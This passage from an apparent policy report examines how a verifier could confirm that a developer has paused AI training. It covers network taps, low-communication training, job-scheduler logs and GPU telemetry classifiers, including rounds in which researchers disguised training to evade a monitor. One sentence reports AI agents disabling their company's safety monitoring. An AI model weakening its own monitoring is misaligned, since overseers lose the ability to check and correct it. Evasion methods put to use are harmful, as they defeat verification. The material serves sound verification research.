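The position of a network tap determines which traffic it can record.

| Position | What a tap records there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Between accelerators in one server or rack | Tensor-parallel exchanges and all other traffic between the chips | Little, but these links are the hardest to tap |
| Between servers | Gradients, pipeline transfers, expert traffic, prompt caches | Exchanges inside a server or rack |
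| Storage network | Checkpoints, training data, stored weights | Exchanges among accelerators |
| Site boundary | Requests, answers, traffic with other sites | Everything that stays inside |

Baker and colleagues consider the links between individual chips very difficult to tap. These links carry terabytes per second over proprietary technology such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which would have to be replaced or modified. The links between servers carry around 100 GB/s, follow more open specifications and use parts that are easier to replace. A tap that stored all the traffic on one of these links would still fill a 1 TB drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to log random samples or analyse the data as it passes. Flow records like Huawei's are far smaller because they leave out the content.

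A single tap between servers is not enough to capture all their traffic. Large networks have several equal paths between two servers, and Lin and colleagues explain that the usual routing method assigns each flow to one of them. They note that Meta and Alibaba both kept this method in their AI networks. A tap on one path would record some flows completely and miss the others, so the verifier would have to tap all the paths or, more simply, the links that connect the servers to the network.

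The site boundary has far fewer links, and Cankaya and colleagues propose to monitor all of them. Their device would sit just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic. It would compute hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change, of everything that passes. It would send only the hashes to the verifier, and the operator would keep the data. Later the verifier could pick hashes at random and require the operator to show, in a secured facility, that the matching data came from declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

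No one has yet built the device, and its use for confirming a pause is limited because training that stays inside the site sends nothing through the boundary. Cankaya and colleagues state that their taps would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but would not directly prevent the work. A large site might still leak up to 40 Mbit/s by hiding data in the model's answers, enough to move a 1 TB model in under three days, though they regard this as a worst case and suggest ways to reduce it. An operator who had promised to stop training could also keep the new weights on site until the pause ended.

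### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the content of the traffic but usually leaves its timing, its volume and the addresses at both ends visible. The flow records from Huawei's cloud contain only this information, so Jiang and colleagues' method should work about as well on encrypted training traffic.

Encrypted traffic at the boundary is also revealing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) recorded the encrypted answers of ten language models to the same prompt, 100 times each, and plotted how each model's traffic varied over time. It treats these patterns as a privacy risk because an eavesdropper may be able to infer the model and the type of prompt. A verifier could use the patterns to help confirm a claim that a site is serving customers, but they would not show whether some of its accelerators were training at the same time.

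Baker and colleagues also propose checking the content of the traffic. The verifier would install a tap on every accelerator or, with less coverage, on every server. The taps would log random samples of the data going in and out, including kernels, the small programs that accelerators run. Computers that both sides have secured would then compare the samples with the operator's declaration and re-run some of the logged work. The operator would have to either leave the traffic unencrypted or give these computers the encryption keys. Both sides would also have to inspect the taps, since a tap could be used for spying.

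To compare the declared program with the traffic, a verifier could derive the expected traffic from the program or reconstruct the program from the traffic. Baker and colleagues call this step "an unsolved problem". Confirming that a cluster only serves may not require a complete solution. It would be enough to show that none of the logged kernels and data belong to a backward pass or an optimizer update, which seems easier than proving that a particular program ran. Baker and colleagues do not test this narrower check either, and the sampling would have to be dense enough to catch a small training run.

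### Training that communicates less

All of this assumes that the copies of a model exchange gradients in every iteration, but they do not have to. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training, 2023), each group of accelerators trains its own copy for a number of iterations without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes in their weights since the last exchange and continue from the result. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, traces how later versions reduced the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, and Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, lets groups with different chips or partial failures keep working without waiting for each other. Other methods compress the changes before sending them. The training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, compressed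 them by a factor of 146 with hardly any loss of quality, and its hardware spent 94.5% of its time computing.

Developers have ordinary reasons to use these methods, mainly to train across sites that are far apart. As with power smoothing, a verifier may therefore find them at a company that isn't hiding anything.

In the 70-billion-weight example, one copy with its optimizer state would need about 1 TB, going by the ratio of memory to weights in Rahman's simulations. Each copy would occupy two of the servers, so the cluster would hold 16 copies. Many of the simulated runs exchange changes about every 19 iterations and compress them by a factor of 150, which together cut the traffic by a factor of about 2,850. The 16 copies would then send each other about 0.4 GB/s, less than 1% of the prompt-cache traffic when the same cluster serves with separate prefill and decode.

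The two servers that share a copy of the model still exchange data in every iteration, and a tap between them could record this regular pattern. On newer hardware, the exchange may stay inside a single rack and never reach the switches. A rack of NVIDIA's GB200s connects 72 accelerators with 13.8 TB of memory, which at the same ratio of memory to weights could hold the training state of a model with nearly a trillion weights. The verifier would then need taps inside the rack, where they are hardest to install, or a different kind of evidence, such as telemetry.

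The exchanges can also be infrequent. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). One minute of flow records, which was plenty for Huawei's training jobs, would usually contain no exchange between the groups. Recording for days would help only if the verifier could pick out the exchanges from the rest of the traffic.

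Low-communication training loses some efficiency because the copies drift apart between exchanges. In Rahman's simulations, two groups achieved about 80% of what the same amount of computation would achieve in a single cluster, 34 groups achieved 37%, and 625 groups achieved 15%. Each simulated group has the computing power of at most 16 H100s, and the runs may last two years. For a pause of a few weeks, the more relevant case is a developer who divides an existing large cluster into a few big groups, which would probably cause a modest loss. The simulation figures are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the efficiency formulas to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, and the largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used about a hundredth of the computation of the larger simulated runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says it is unclear whether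 the method can keep up with the most advanced models, but warns that if it does, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

When the groups are at different sites, their exchanges cross a site boundary, where taps are easiest to install. But Rahman estimates that a site could take part in a run of more than 10^25 operations with less than 40 Mbit/s of traffic, below the average upload speed of a US household. An operator could vary that traffic considerably without slowing the training. If a developer divides a run among several cloud companies, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that the volume of data and the addresses involved might reveal the run, but only if the companies shared their records. Rahman considers internet monitoring likely to be ineffective and puts more trust in registers of chip ownership and in whistleblowers.

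## Job-scheduler records and clusters that switch between training and serving

On most large clusters, a job scheduler assigns work to machines and stores an entry for each job, often with a descriptive name. These entries are a more direct account of what the accelerators are doing than readings from a power meter or network tap, from which a verifier has to infer the activity. They take almost no effort to collect and can go back years, but they are weaker as evidence because the operator and its staff write them.

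### What a scheduler records

Many research clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler for batch jobs, which run and then end. Kubernetes manages containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run, and is more common for services that should stay up indefinitely. Large companies often build their own systems on top of one or the other. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes two clusters at Acme, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's data centre: Seren, whose scheduler was built on Slurm, and Kalos, whose scheduler was built on Kubernetes. Together they had 4,704 A100 GPUs.

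Acme's entries give when each job was submitted, started and ended, the processors and memory requested, the working directory, and whether the job completed, failed or was cancelled. Slurm can also list a job's name and owner, the machines it ran on and any restarts.

Some job datasets contain only finished jobs. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (2024) used about ten months of Slurm data in which a job appears only after it ends. Such data collected during a pause would omit a training run still in progress, so a verifier also needs the list of running jobs. Kubernetes deletes its event records after an hour by default, so they are lost unless the operator exports them.

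A log also omits work that bypasses the scheduler. For example, engineers can take a machine out of service for repairs and start programs on it directly. A verifier therefore has to compare the log with an inventory of the hardware. For each machine, the hours spent running jobs, sitting idle and undergoing repair should add up to the length of the pause.

### A stop, a new name, a restart and a move

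Suppose a developer with 64 eight-GPU machines promises to stop all training at noon on 3 March. An invented log might contain these entries:

| Job | Name | Owner | Machines | Start | End | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | pretrain-a | research | 1–32 | 1 March, 08:00 | 3 March, 12:00 | Cancelled |
| 4180 | chat-service | product | 1–32 | 3 March, 12:20 | – | Running |
| 4102 | pretrain-b | research | 33–48 | 1 March, 09:00 | 3 March, 11:58 | Cancelled |
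| 4177 | batch-eval | research | 33–48 | 3 March, 12:06 | – | Running |
| 4103 | pretrain-c | research | 49–56 | 2 March, 10:00 | 3 March, 11:40 | Machine failed, requeued |
| 4103 | pretrain-c | research | 49–56 | 3 March, 14:10 | – | Running, restart 1 |
| 4104 | pretrain-d | research | 57–64 | 2 March, 15:00 | 3 March, 11:55 | Completed |

Run A looks like a real stop. It ended on time, and another team's service took over its machines.

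Run B also ended on time, but eight minutes later the same team started job 4177, which was the same size, on the same machines. This job may be an evaluation of the half-trained model, as its name suggests, or run B under a new name.

Run C failed before noon, and the scheduler requeued it and restarted it two hours after the deadline. This could happen without anyone deciding to break the promise, because schedulers often retry failed jobs automatically. Run D looks finished, but it could have continued from its last checkpoint at another site, and the verifier would need that site's log to find out.

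The training program's output could settle the case of run B. Most training programs print each iteration's number and the model's current error. The Acme study used such output to reconstruct two long pretraining runs from their many restarts, by noting the first and last iteration of each attempt. If run B stopped at iteration 41,000 and job 4177 begins there, job 4177 is a continuation of run B. Storage records could also help, because an evaluation and a continued run would both read run B's last checkpoint, but only the continued run would then write new ones.

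A job's final state is less informative. Konishi and colleagues found that cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5% of the time that jobs held GPUs on the SAKURAONE cluster. Developers there typically set a generous limit on the number of training steps and stopped a run by hand once it no longer improved. Because training runs normally end this way, a verifier cannot treat a "cancelled" status as evidence that the developer cut a run short to keep a promise.

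Restarts are just as ordinary. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) cites 419 failures during the pretraining of Llama 3.1, an average of one every three hours. At that rate, a run that continued through a two-week pause would fail about 112 times. A single run can thus fill many entries, which the verifier has to join before judging the run's size. Joining entries also changes the average job length. According to *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), jobs in a trace from Microsoft's Philly cluster last 17,398 seconds on average, or just under five hours, if each attempt counts as a separate job. The average is higher if a job's attempts are counted together.

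### What published traces show about job types

Several companies and laboratories have published traces (anonymized scheduler records, usually with some hardware readings) to help researchers improve scheduling. The clusters' users had little reason to mislabel their jobs, so the traces show how well a verifier could tell job types apart if nobody falsified the records.

The older traces hardly test this because they cover only training. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) studied 96,260 jobs that ran in late 2017 on Philly, a training-only service. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published 3,430 labelled jobs, also all training. Its classifiers had to use a minute of GPU readings, without the scheduler's records, to identify which of 26 neural networks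 a job was training. The best reached 93% accuracy on readings from the middle of a job, and the same method reached 82% on the first minute, when many jobs may still be loading data.

Alibaba's PAI trace from 2020 mixes training and inference on 6,742 GPUs. But Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2022) explain in *MLaaS in the Wild* that the scheduler dealt only with containers and had no information about whether a container was running training or inference. They examined some jobs by hand and added the names of the applications. One weak hint in the records is whether all parts of a job have to start at the same moment. Distributed training often needs this because the accelerators wait for one another, but a large model served across several machines may need it too.

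At Acme, researchers sorted jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as the job name. In the Kalos cluster, pretraining made up 3.2% of GPU jobs and 94.0% of GPU time, while evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs but 0.8% of GPU time. Pretraining jobs often requested more than 100 GPUs, while evaluation jobs usually requested fewer than four. The laboratory served its models on a separate cluster, so the trace cannot show whether job names and sizes would also distinguish training from serving.

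When a few large jobs use most of a cluster's GPU time, a verifier can pick them out by size, which is harder to misstate than a name. In Kalos, jobs with at least 256 GPUs used more than 96% of GPU time, so a verifier could examine those jobs closely, whatever their names, and leave less than 4% of the time unexamined. This would work less well on SAKURAONE, where jobs on 17 or more machines used 73.3% of GPU time.

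A job's size and activity together can also cast doubt on its name. Job 4177 in the invented log is named an evaluation but runs on 128 GPUs, far more than evaluations usually used at Acme. Evaluations also tend to leave GPUs idle. In one coding test at Acme, loading the model and preparing data took 29.5% of the time, and checking the programs the model had written took another 19.0%. By contrast, Konishi and colleagues found a median GPU utilization of 98.4% in jobs on 17 to 32 machines, which were mainly pretraining. If job 4177 kept its GPUs that busy for days, a verifier would have good reason to ask what it was.

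Newer traces are larger, but they still depend on what users declare. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of Alibaba's internal cluster in 2025, with 155,410 GPUs and 14 million jobs. Based on information from the cluster's users, 54.6% of the workload was online inference (answering requests as they arrive), 21.6% was offline inference (processing large batches with no one waiting) and 19.5% was training. Departments that rent machines from their own company have little reason to mislabel jobs, but a developer that had promised to pause training would have a motive. The trace also leaves out the pretraining of the largest models, which usually runs on dedicated clusters and is the work a pause would most likely concern.

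Without such labels, the records can reveal very little. *OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) collected records of about 500,000 Slurm jobs from a shared AI cluster at Harvard and could identify only 903 that appeared to be running vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. To protect privacy, the study did not read users' job scripts. It concluded that the scheduler's records showed how a GPU was used but not what was running on it.

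An inspector might be allowed to read a job's source code and printed output. SchedMate, a system built by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to extract the name of the model, the dataset and the planned number of training steps from the code. It then follows the job's progress through the output. *ARGUS* (2026), a tracing system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, produces a more detailed record. It runs inside each training process and logs how long each phase of training takes on the GPU, along with the start and duration of every kernel. Such a trace could show backward passes and optimizer updates directly.

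Both systems help operators run their clusters efficiently, and neither tested whether an operator was telling the truth. A verifier would have to establish that the code on file is the code that ran and that the operator left tracing on everywhere. There seem to be no published detection or false-alarm rates for scheduler records when the operator has a reason to mislabel jobs.

### Machines that change work overnight

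Even a complete and honest log may show a cluster switching between training and serving every few hours. The clearest example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that described the serving system for its V3 and R1 models in early 2025. According to that description, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek uses all its nodes for serving at the busiest hours of the day and moves some to research and training at night, when demand falls.

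Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language news site, reports the node counts from DeepSeek's account. Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, the two models occupied 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average, with eight H800 GPUs in each. If the peak was the whole fleet, an average of about 51 nodes, or 410 GPUs, were free for other work. Over a two-week pause this would come to

410 × 24 × 14 ≈ 138,000 GPU-hours

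which is an upper limit on the training that DeepSeek could fit into the gaps, since research takes some of the time too. It equals nearly three days on 2,048 GPUs, the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 according to *How DeepSeek Did It*. The serving fleet had 2,224 GPUs at its peak. The two fleets need not be the same machines, but DeepSeek evidently served the public with about as many GPUs as it had used to train the models.

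At a site that serves by day and trains at night, an inspector who visited only in the afternoon might find every node serving and conclude that training had stopped. The records therefore have to cover nights too. If DeepSeek did pause training, it would still use fewer nodes for serving at night, so the verifier would need to know what the freed nodes did instead of training.

Alibaba also lends out serving machines at night, though apparently mostly for batch inference. Li and colleagues report that teams reserve spare capacity for busy periods, and that the idle reserve can reach 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. Teams can release this capacity to low-priority jobs, which cost less but have to give up the machines on demand. Almost all offline inference runs at low priority, but only 5.9% of training does, probably because interruptions can set back a long run.

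Operators sometimes give one project a whole cluster. SAKURA internet, which runs SAKURAONE, gave a medical language-model project exclusive use of the cluster's 800 GPUs. From mid-January 2025, the project regularly submitted jobs on 17 to 32 machines to continue pretraining two existing models. From mid-February, jobs on 3 to 16 machines became more common, which Konishi and colleagues interpret as a move to fine-tuning. A verifier who noticed only that large jobs were becoming rarer might have mistaken this shift for a pause in training.

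When a cluster is leased, a verifier also has to establish whose training has stopped. A developer that pauses could lease its cluster to another company that trains there, so the cluster would still be used for training even though the developer had kept its commitment. The developer could also continue its own run on machines rented elsewhere. The owner's records may show only that one customer has the whole cluster, while the individual jobs appear in the customer's scheduler. To check a claimed pause, a verifier would need the lease dates and both companies' logs.

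### Work that resembles serving

A single optimizer update would refute a claim that a site "only serves", but a site can do most of the work of a training run without making any updates.

Reinforcement learning is the most important case, because generating the attempts is the same work as serving. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so generation is only a quarter of the total. It takes a much larger share of the time, because decode uses the chips inefficiently. Suppose the chips reach 5% of their top speed during generation and 40% during training. The time per token is then in the ratio

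1 / 0.05 : 3 / 0.40 = 20 : 7.5

so generation occupies 73% of the accelerators' time. If the developer discards half the attempts before training, the share rises to 84%.

The scheduler may list a reinforcement learning run as a single job, or as a large inference job beside a small training job. The inference and training jobs can also run at different sites. The site that generates the attempts then makes no optimizer updates, so its operator could truthfully deny training anything there. The site would differ from an ordinary inference service in that it regularly receives new weights and its requests come from a training program instead of customers. A useful promise to stop reinforcement learning would therefore have to cover generating attempts as well as updating the model.

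Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Developers use existing models to write text on which they later train new ones. Generating this text during a pause changes no weights, but it may benefit the next training run. Alibaba's trace groups data generation with model evaluation under offline inference, so a verifier could not tell them apart even if the job were labelled correctly. Whether a developer may generate data during a pause depends on what it promised, and the announcements of 2026 mostly did not address this.

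Evaluation is easier to justify, and OpenAI said its evaluations would continue during its August pause. Evaluation records can also help a verifier. Researchers at Acme regularly evaluated checkpoints of runs in progress. If a developer keeps evaluating new checkpoints after a claimed stop, some run is probably still producing them. Repeated tests of one old checkpoint are much more consistent with a pause.

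A promise that limits only large runs may allow small fine-tuning jobs, but these can still be part of a large project. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (DeepSeek, 2024) describes pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, followed by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and then reinforcement learning. A limit on each job would also miss the combined compute of several jobs. If the limit is 5,000 GPU-hours, a job on 128 GPUs can run for 39 hours without exceeding it, but twenty such jobs, each starting from the previous one's checkpoint, add up to about 100,000 GPU-hours on one model. The verifier has to trace the checkpoints from job to job and apply the limit to the total.

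### Records that could contradict the log

Scheduler records are more specific than power-meter readings, and a register of chip use like the one Scher and Thiergart propose could start from them. But an operator that breaks a promise can also falsify or delete entries. AI agents may interfere with software records too. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

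The best check is a record that someone else keeps for their own reasons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify a ban on certain AI research, including an obligation to keep records and disclose them on request, and using financial intelligence to find rentals of AI chips. Neither side of a rental can easily falsify payments alone, because the cloud provider wants to charge for every hour and the customer does not want to pay for hours it did not use. If a developer claims to have given up 1,000 rented machines but keeps paying for them, the invoices contradict the claim, though they would not show what the machines were doing.

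A verifier can use sales records to check whether there was enough customer demand to keep the machines busy. By Wenxuecity's figures, DeepSeek's models generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, or about 8,600 per second for each of the 226.75 nodes in use on average. If DeepSeek had listed all 278 nodes as serving for the whole day, the same output would come to about 7,000 tokens per second per node, and a verifier who knew the usual rate could ask what the other 51 nodes had been doing. But a difference of under 20% could also have innocent causes, such as longer prompts or spare capacity held for busy periods. Free use doesn't appear on invoices either, so this method would find only large discrepancies.

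Storage records may be better at exposing training that the log lists as serving. According to the Acme study, a common training method needs 2 bytes of memory per weight for the weights, 2 for the gradients and 12 for the optimizer state. A checkpoint from which training can resume needs the weights and the optimizer state, or 14 bytes per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, this is 980 GB, compared with 140 GB for the weights alone. If a job listed as serving a 70-billion-weight model writes a new 980 GB file every hour, its label is probably wrong. An operator that runs its own storage could alter these records too, but it would have to keep them consistent with the scheduler's. An outside storage company's records would be stronger evidence.

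Energy readings can contradict a log entry that lists machines as idle. Based on measurements by Latif and colleagues, 32 eight-GPU machines would use about 1,430 kWh in a day when idle and 6,080 kWh in a day when training a language model. An independent meter on those racks would easily show the difference, but it would help little if the log listed the same machines as serving at full load.

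## Experiments with the accelerator's own telemetry

An accelerator measures its own power, temperature and memory use, and these readings do not depend on what the operator's staff name a job. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published an experiment on whether the readings alone can show that a chip is training. The readings almost always could when nobody had altered them. But an operator that has broken a promise to stop training controls the server that passes the readings on, and today's GPUs do not prevent it from changing them.

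### Nine readings a second

NVIDIA's GPUs come with NVML, a software library that lets a program on the server request basic readings. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these readings: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. Requesting them once a second does not measurably slow the job. The readings also contain none of the model's weights or training data, so a developer has less reason to refuse to share them.

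The team recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, for a total of 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were serving runs and 185 were runs of other kinds, such as scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idling. The team disguised 421 of the training runs.

Software cut each recording into short windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 numbers for each window. These included the average power, how much the power varied, and how closely the readings resembled those from a few seconds earlier. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers.

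The version of the classifier the team proposes for real use works in two stages. The first uses every telemetry measurement to separate machine learning from all other work. The second separates training from serving and ignores the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. If it used those levels, the classifier might learn only how much power particular chips and models draw, and an operator could fool it by adjusting the levels.

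With 30-second windows, the random forest was 98.2% accurate, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. These figures cover nearly all the runs, including disguised runs of kinds the classifier had been trained on. When the team tested the classifier on a type of ordinary job left out of its training data, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

About 97% of the classifier's alarms were correct, but more than half of the windows contained training. A far smaller share of its alarms would be correct at a site where training is rare.

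When trained on data from eight of the GPU models, the classifier also identified ordinary jobs on the ninth with over 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A verifier therefore needs recordings from several kinds of data-centre chip, but probably not from every new model.

### Why a snapshot is not enough

A simpler test would measure how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. This ratio is low for decode but high for both training and prefill, so a high ratio would not by itself show that the chip is training.

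Suppose a layer of a model has n × n weights and processes b tokens at once, with two bytes per value. The multiplication takes 2bn² operations. The chip reads 2n² bytes of weights and 2bn bytes of inputs, and writes 2bn bytes of outputs. The number of operations per byte is therefore

2bn² / (2n² + 4bn) = bn / (n + 2b)

With n = 8,192, a decode step for 64 answers has a ratio of 63. Prefill of a 4,000-token prompt and a forward pass on 4,000 tokens of training text both have a ratio of about 2,020. The two multiplications in the backward pass involve matrices of the same sizes, so each has the same ratio. The extra work that distinguishes training therefore adds arithmetic and memory traffic in the same proportion as the forward pass and leaves the ratio unchanged.

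Rahman and Tajdari checked this on an H100 with 286 configurations that did no training. Of these, 101 (35%) fell within training's range, including image classifiers with large batches and language models in prefill. The team had looked for difficult cases, so a random sample of real services might overlap less. But a busy chatbot does a lot of prefill, and a verifier who relied on snapshots would keep mistaking it for training.

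Patterns over time are more informative because a training run repeats the same cycle for hours, while activity during serving varies with the requests. Memory use also tends to rise at the start of a training run and then level off. One reading a second is too slow to follow a one-second iteration, so the classifier must depend partly on slower patterns. Some of the 166 numbers it uses describe how memory fills in the first 30 seconds, which would not help a verifier who arrives in the middle of a run.

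### Five rounds of disguise

The researchers then acted as both evader and monitor. They altered training runs so that the classifier would mistake them for something else, then retrained it on recordings of the new disguises. Over five rounds they tried 20 families of disguise, and in the last round the evader could study the classifier itself.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Detection rate before retraining | Detection rate for a family left out of the retraining |
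|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered activity | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Lower memory use or imitation of other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed with serving | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Disguised training across up to eight GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

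After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. The last column is a better guide to real use, because an operator would presumably try a disguise the verifier had not seen. The average detection rate in that test was 92.2% across all 20 families.

The multi-GPU results matter most for checking a claimed pause, because leading models are trained on many chips. The classifier detected each of the four families of disguised multi-GPU training at least 99.6% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to communication between GPUs, which leaves a pattern in each chip's readings, and they expect larger runs to remain easy to recognize for the same reason. That seems plausible for ordinary training, but they did not test low-communication training, which removes much of that pattern.

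The detection rate was lowest, at 42.6%, for the family in which the evader knew the classifier and used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. When the evader knew the classifier but trained the full model, the rate was 87.4%. Developers use LoRA to adapt existing models, not to pretrain new ones, so the low rate is a bigger problem for verifying a promise to stop all fine-tuning than for verifying a promise to stop pretraining.

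Disguising training usually slows it down. If only a tenth of a chip's time goes to training, a two-week pause allows less than a day and a half of normal progress. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this slowdown makes disguise uneconomic for the largest models, although they did not work out the cost of each disguise. An operator with paying customers might mind less, because the rest of the chip's time would still earn money.

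Some disguises also left traces outside the GPU. For 49 jobs on a desktop computer, the team compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a plug-in meter. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 W during ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 W with certain disguises, which made the main processor work hard. The GPU's own readings left out this extra power. The difference would be harder to find in a large server, because an extra 150 W is about 2% of the power Latif and colleagues measured for eight H100s in training.

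How much weight to give the fifth round is disputed. Rahman and Tajdari call it "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. An online reply, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, argues that no theft would be necessary, because states that distrust each other would insist on inspecting any detector before agreeing to it. The evader would then know how it works from the start.

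The reply seems right about treaties, and Rahman and Tajdari have in any case released their classifier publicly. The reply proposes publishing the method but keeping the measurement times secret, so that the evader at least doesn't know which readings will count. A cloud provider that monitors its customers could more easily keep its version of the classifier private.

### Work that the experiments left out

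The team ran many language models but did not test an ordinary commercial service, which answers many users at once. This is the most important omission, because a developer who claimed that a site only serves models would be running such a service. Continuous batching could make its readings less regular than those of the tested jobs, or a heavy load could keep them as steady as those of a training run. The classifier's false-alarm rate on such services is unknown.

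The runs were also small and short. No test used more than one server with eight GPUs, and the largest model the team trained had 70 billion weights. The 1,404 runs took a total of about 65 hours, or less than three minutes each on average. A real training run has crashes, evaluations and hourly checkpoints, most of which would not occur in a recording this short.

The list of training runs doesn't include reinforcement learning. The classifier might label a reinforcement learning run as serving while the run generates text and as training while it updates the weights.

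The experiments used only NVIDIA chips. Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make AI chips. A verifier would need equivalent readings and new recordings for each type of chip. The disguises all used PyTorch, a standard programming framework. Rahman and Tajdari note that an evader who writes their own low-level GPU programs might hide training better.

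### False alarms across 10,000 chips

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that only serve, and the false-alarm rate of 3.06% applies to them. The classifier would then raise about 306 false alarms in every 30-second window, which comes to about 881,000 a day and 12 million over a two-week pause.

If errors were independent from one window to the next, combining an hour of windows would be enough to tell training from serving. A serving chip would trigger three or four alarms in 120 windows, while a training chip would trigger about 119. A rule that flags only chips with at least 60 alarms in an hour would almost never flag a serving chip. It would miss a chip that trained for only 20 minutes of the hour, but a large run could not make much progress on that schedule.

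At the other extreme, suppose that 3.06% of the serving jobs always look like training and the rest never do. The same 306 chips then trigger an alarm in every window, so collecting readings for two weeks does not correct the error. Using the counters alone, the verifier could not tell these chips from 306 chips that really are training, and so could not rule out about 103,000 chip-hours of training over the two weeks.

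The classifier's errors seem to be strongly correlated between windows from the same job. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and only 98.2% to 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. A two-minute window contains 24 five-second windows, so if the errors were independent, the longer recording should have removed almost all of them. Most of the remaining errors probably come from particular jobs that the classifier misclassifies at any window length.

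Counting alarms across the site has a similar limit. If the chips' errors were independent, the number of false alarms in each window would vary around 306 with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.0306 × 0.9694) ≈ 17

If 100 chips switched from serving to training, the count would rise by about 96, more than five standard deviations, and the verifier would notice at once. But if groups of eight chips share one copy of a model and are misclassified together, the standard deviation is about 49, so the same 100 chips raise the count by only two standard deviations, which happens by chance many times a day. And if changes in the mix of customers' requests move the false-alarm rate between 2% and 4% over the day, the count varies between 200 and 400, and the verifier would hardly notice 100 training chips.

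The chips that raise persistent false alarms probably run only a few kinds of job, so inspectors could examine one example of each kind, record it and retrain the classifier with the recording. The classifier scored perfectly on disguises it had already been trained on, which suggests that this retraining might also work well. Inspectors would have to repeat the process whenever the operator launched a new model or changed its serving software.

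### More detailed counters

More detailed readings might help settle the remaining cases. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a part of NVIDIA's library that provides more and better data than the basic readings and is about as easy to use. Rahman and Tajdari expect that measuring the activity of the chip's matrix-multiplying units and the traffic between GPUs would improve detection, but they used only the nine basic readings to find out how much a simple monitor could do.

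*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is far more intrusive. It uses Nsight Compute, a debugging tool for GPU software, to read 24 counters for each kernel. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies types of serving job with 87–93% accuracy but adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. No operator could run its whole service like this, so a verifier could use the method only for brief spot checks.

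The *Wave* code released by sept-usc checks whether a model in use is at least as large, or at most as large, as the operator claims, but it does not distinguish training from serving. One of its tests needs the model to generate only two tokens.

Even so, Wave could be useful for a pause like OpenAI's second one, in which the company also stopped all inference for its most capable models. A verifier might use it to check that the models still in service were below a certain size. The check would be of little use if a newer model were both smaller and more capable than the old ones, as often happens.

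### Readings that pass through the operator's machine

Every result so far assumes that the readings are true. A reading starts at a sensor in the GPU and passes through the GPU's firmware (its built-in software), the server's driver and a monitoring program before it reaches the verifier. An operator that owns the server controls everything after the GPU and can replace the numbers with false ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an H100 has no sealed log that a verifier could use to check the numbers later.

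Rahman and Tajdari name three protections that a monitor would need, none of which is complete today.

| Protection | What it would prevent | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A protected path from the GPU's sensors to the monitor | Altered readings | Nothing on current GPUs |
| Readings signed with a key inside the chip and tied to a fresh random number from the verifier | Substituted readings and replays of old ones | Chips can sign evidence of their identity and firmware |
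| Proof that the approved monitoring software is running | A tampered monitor, such as one that calls everything serving | Partial support through confidential computing |

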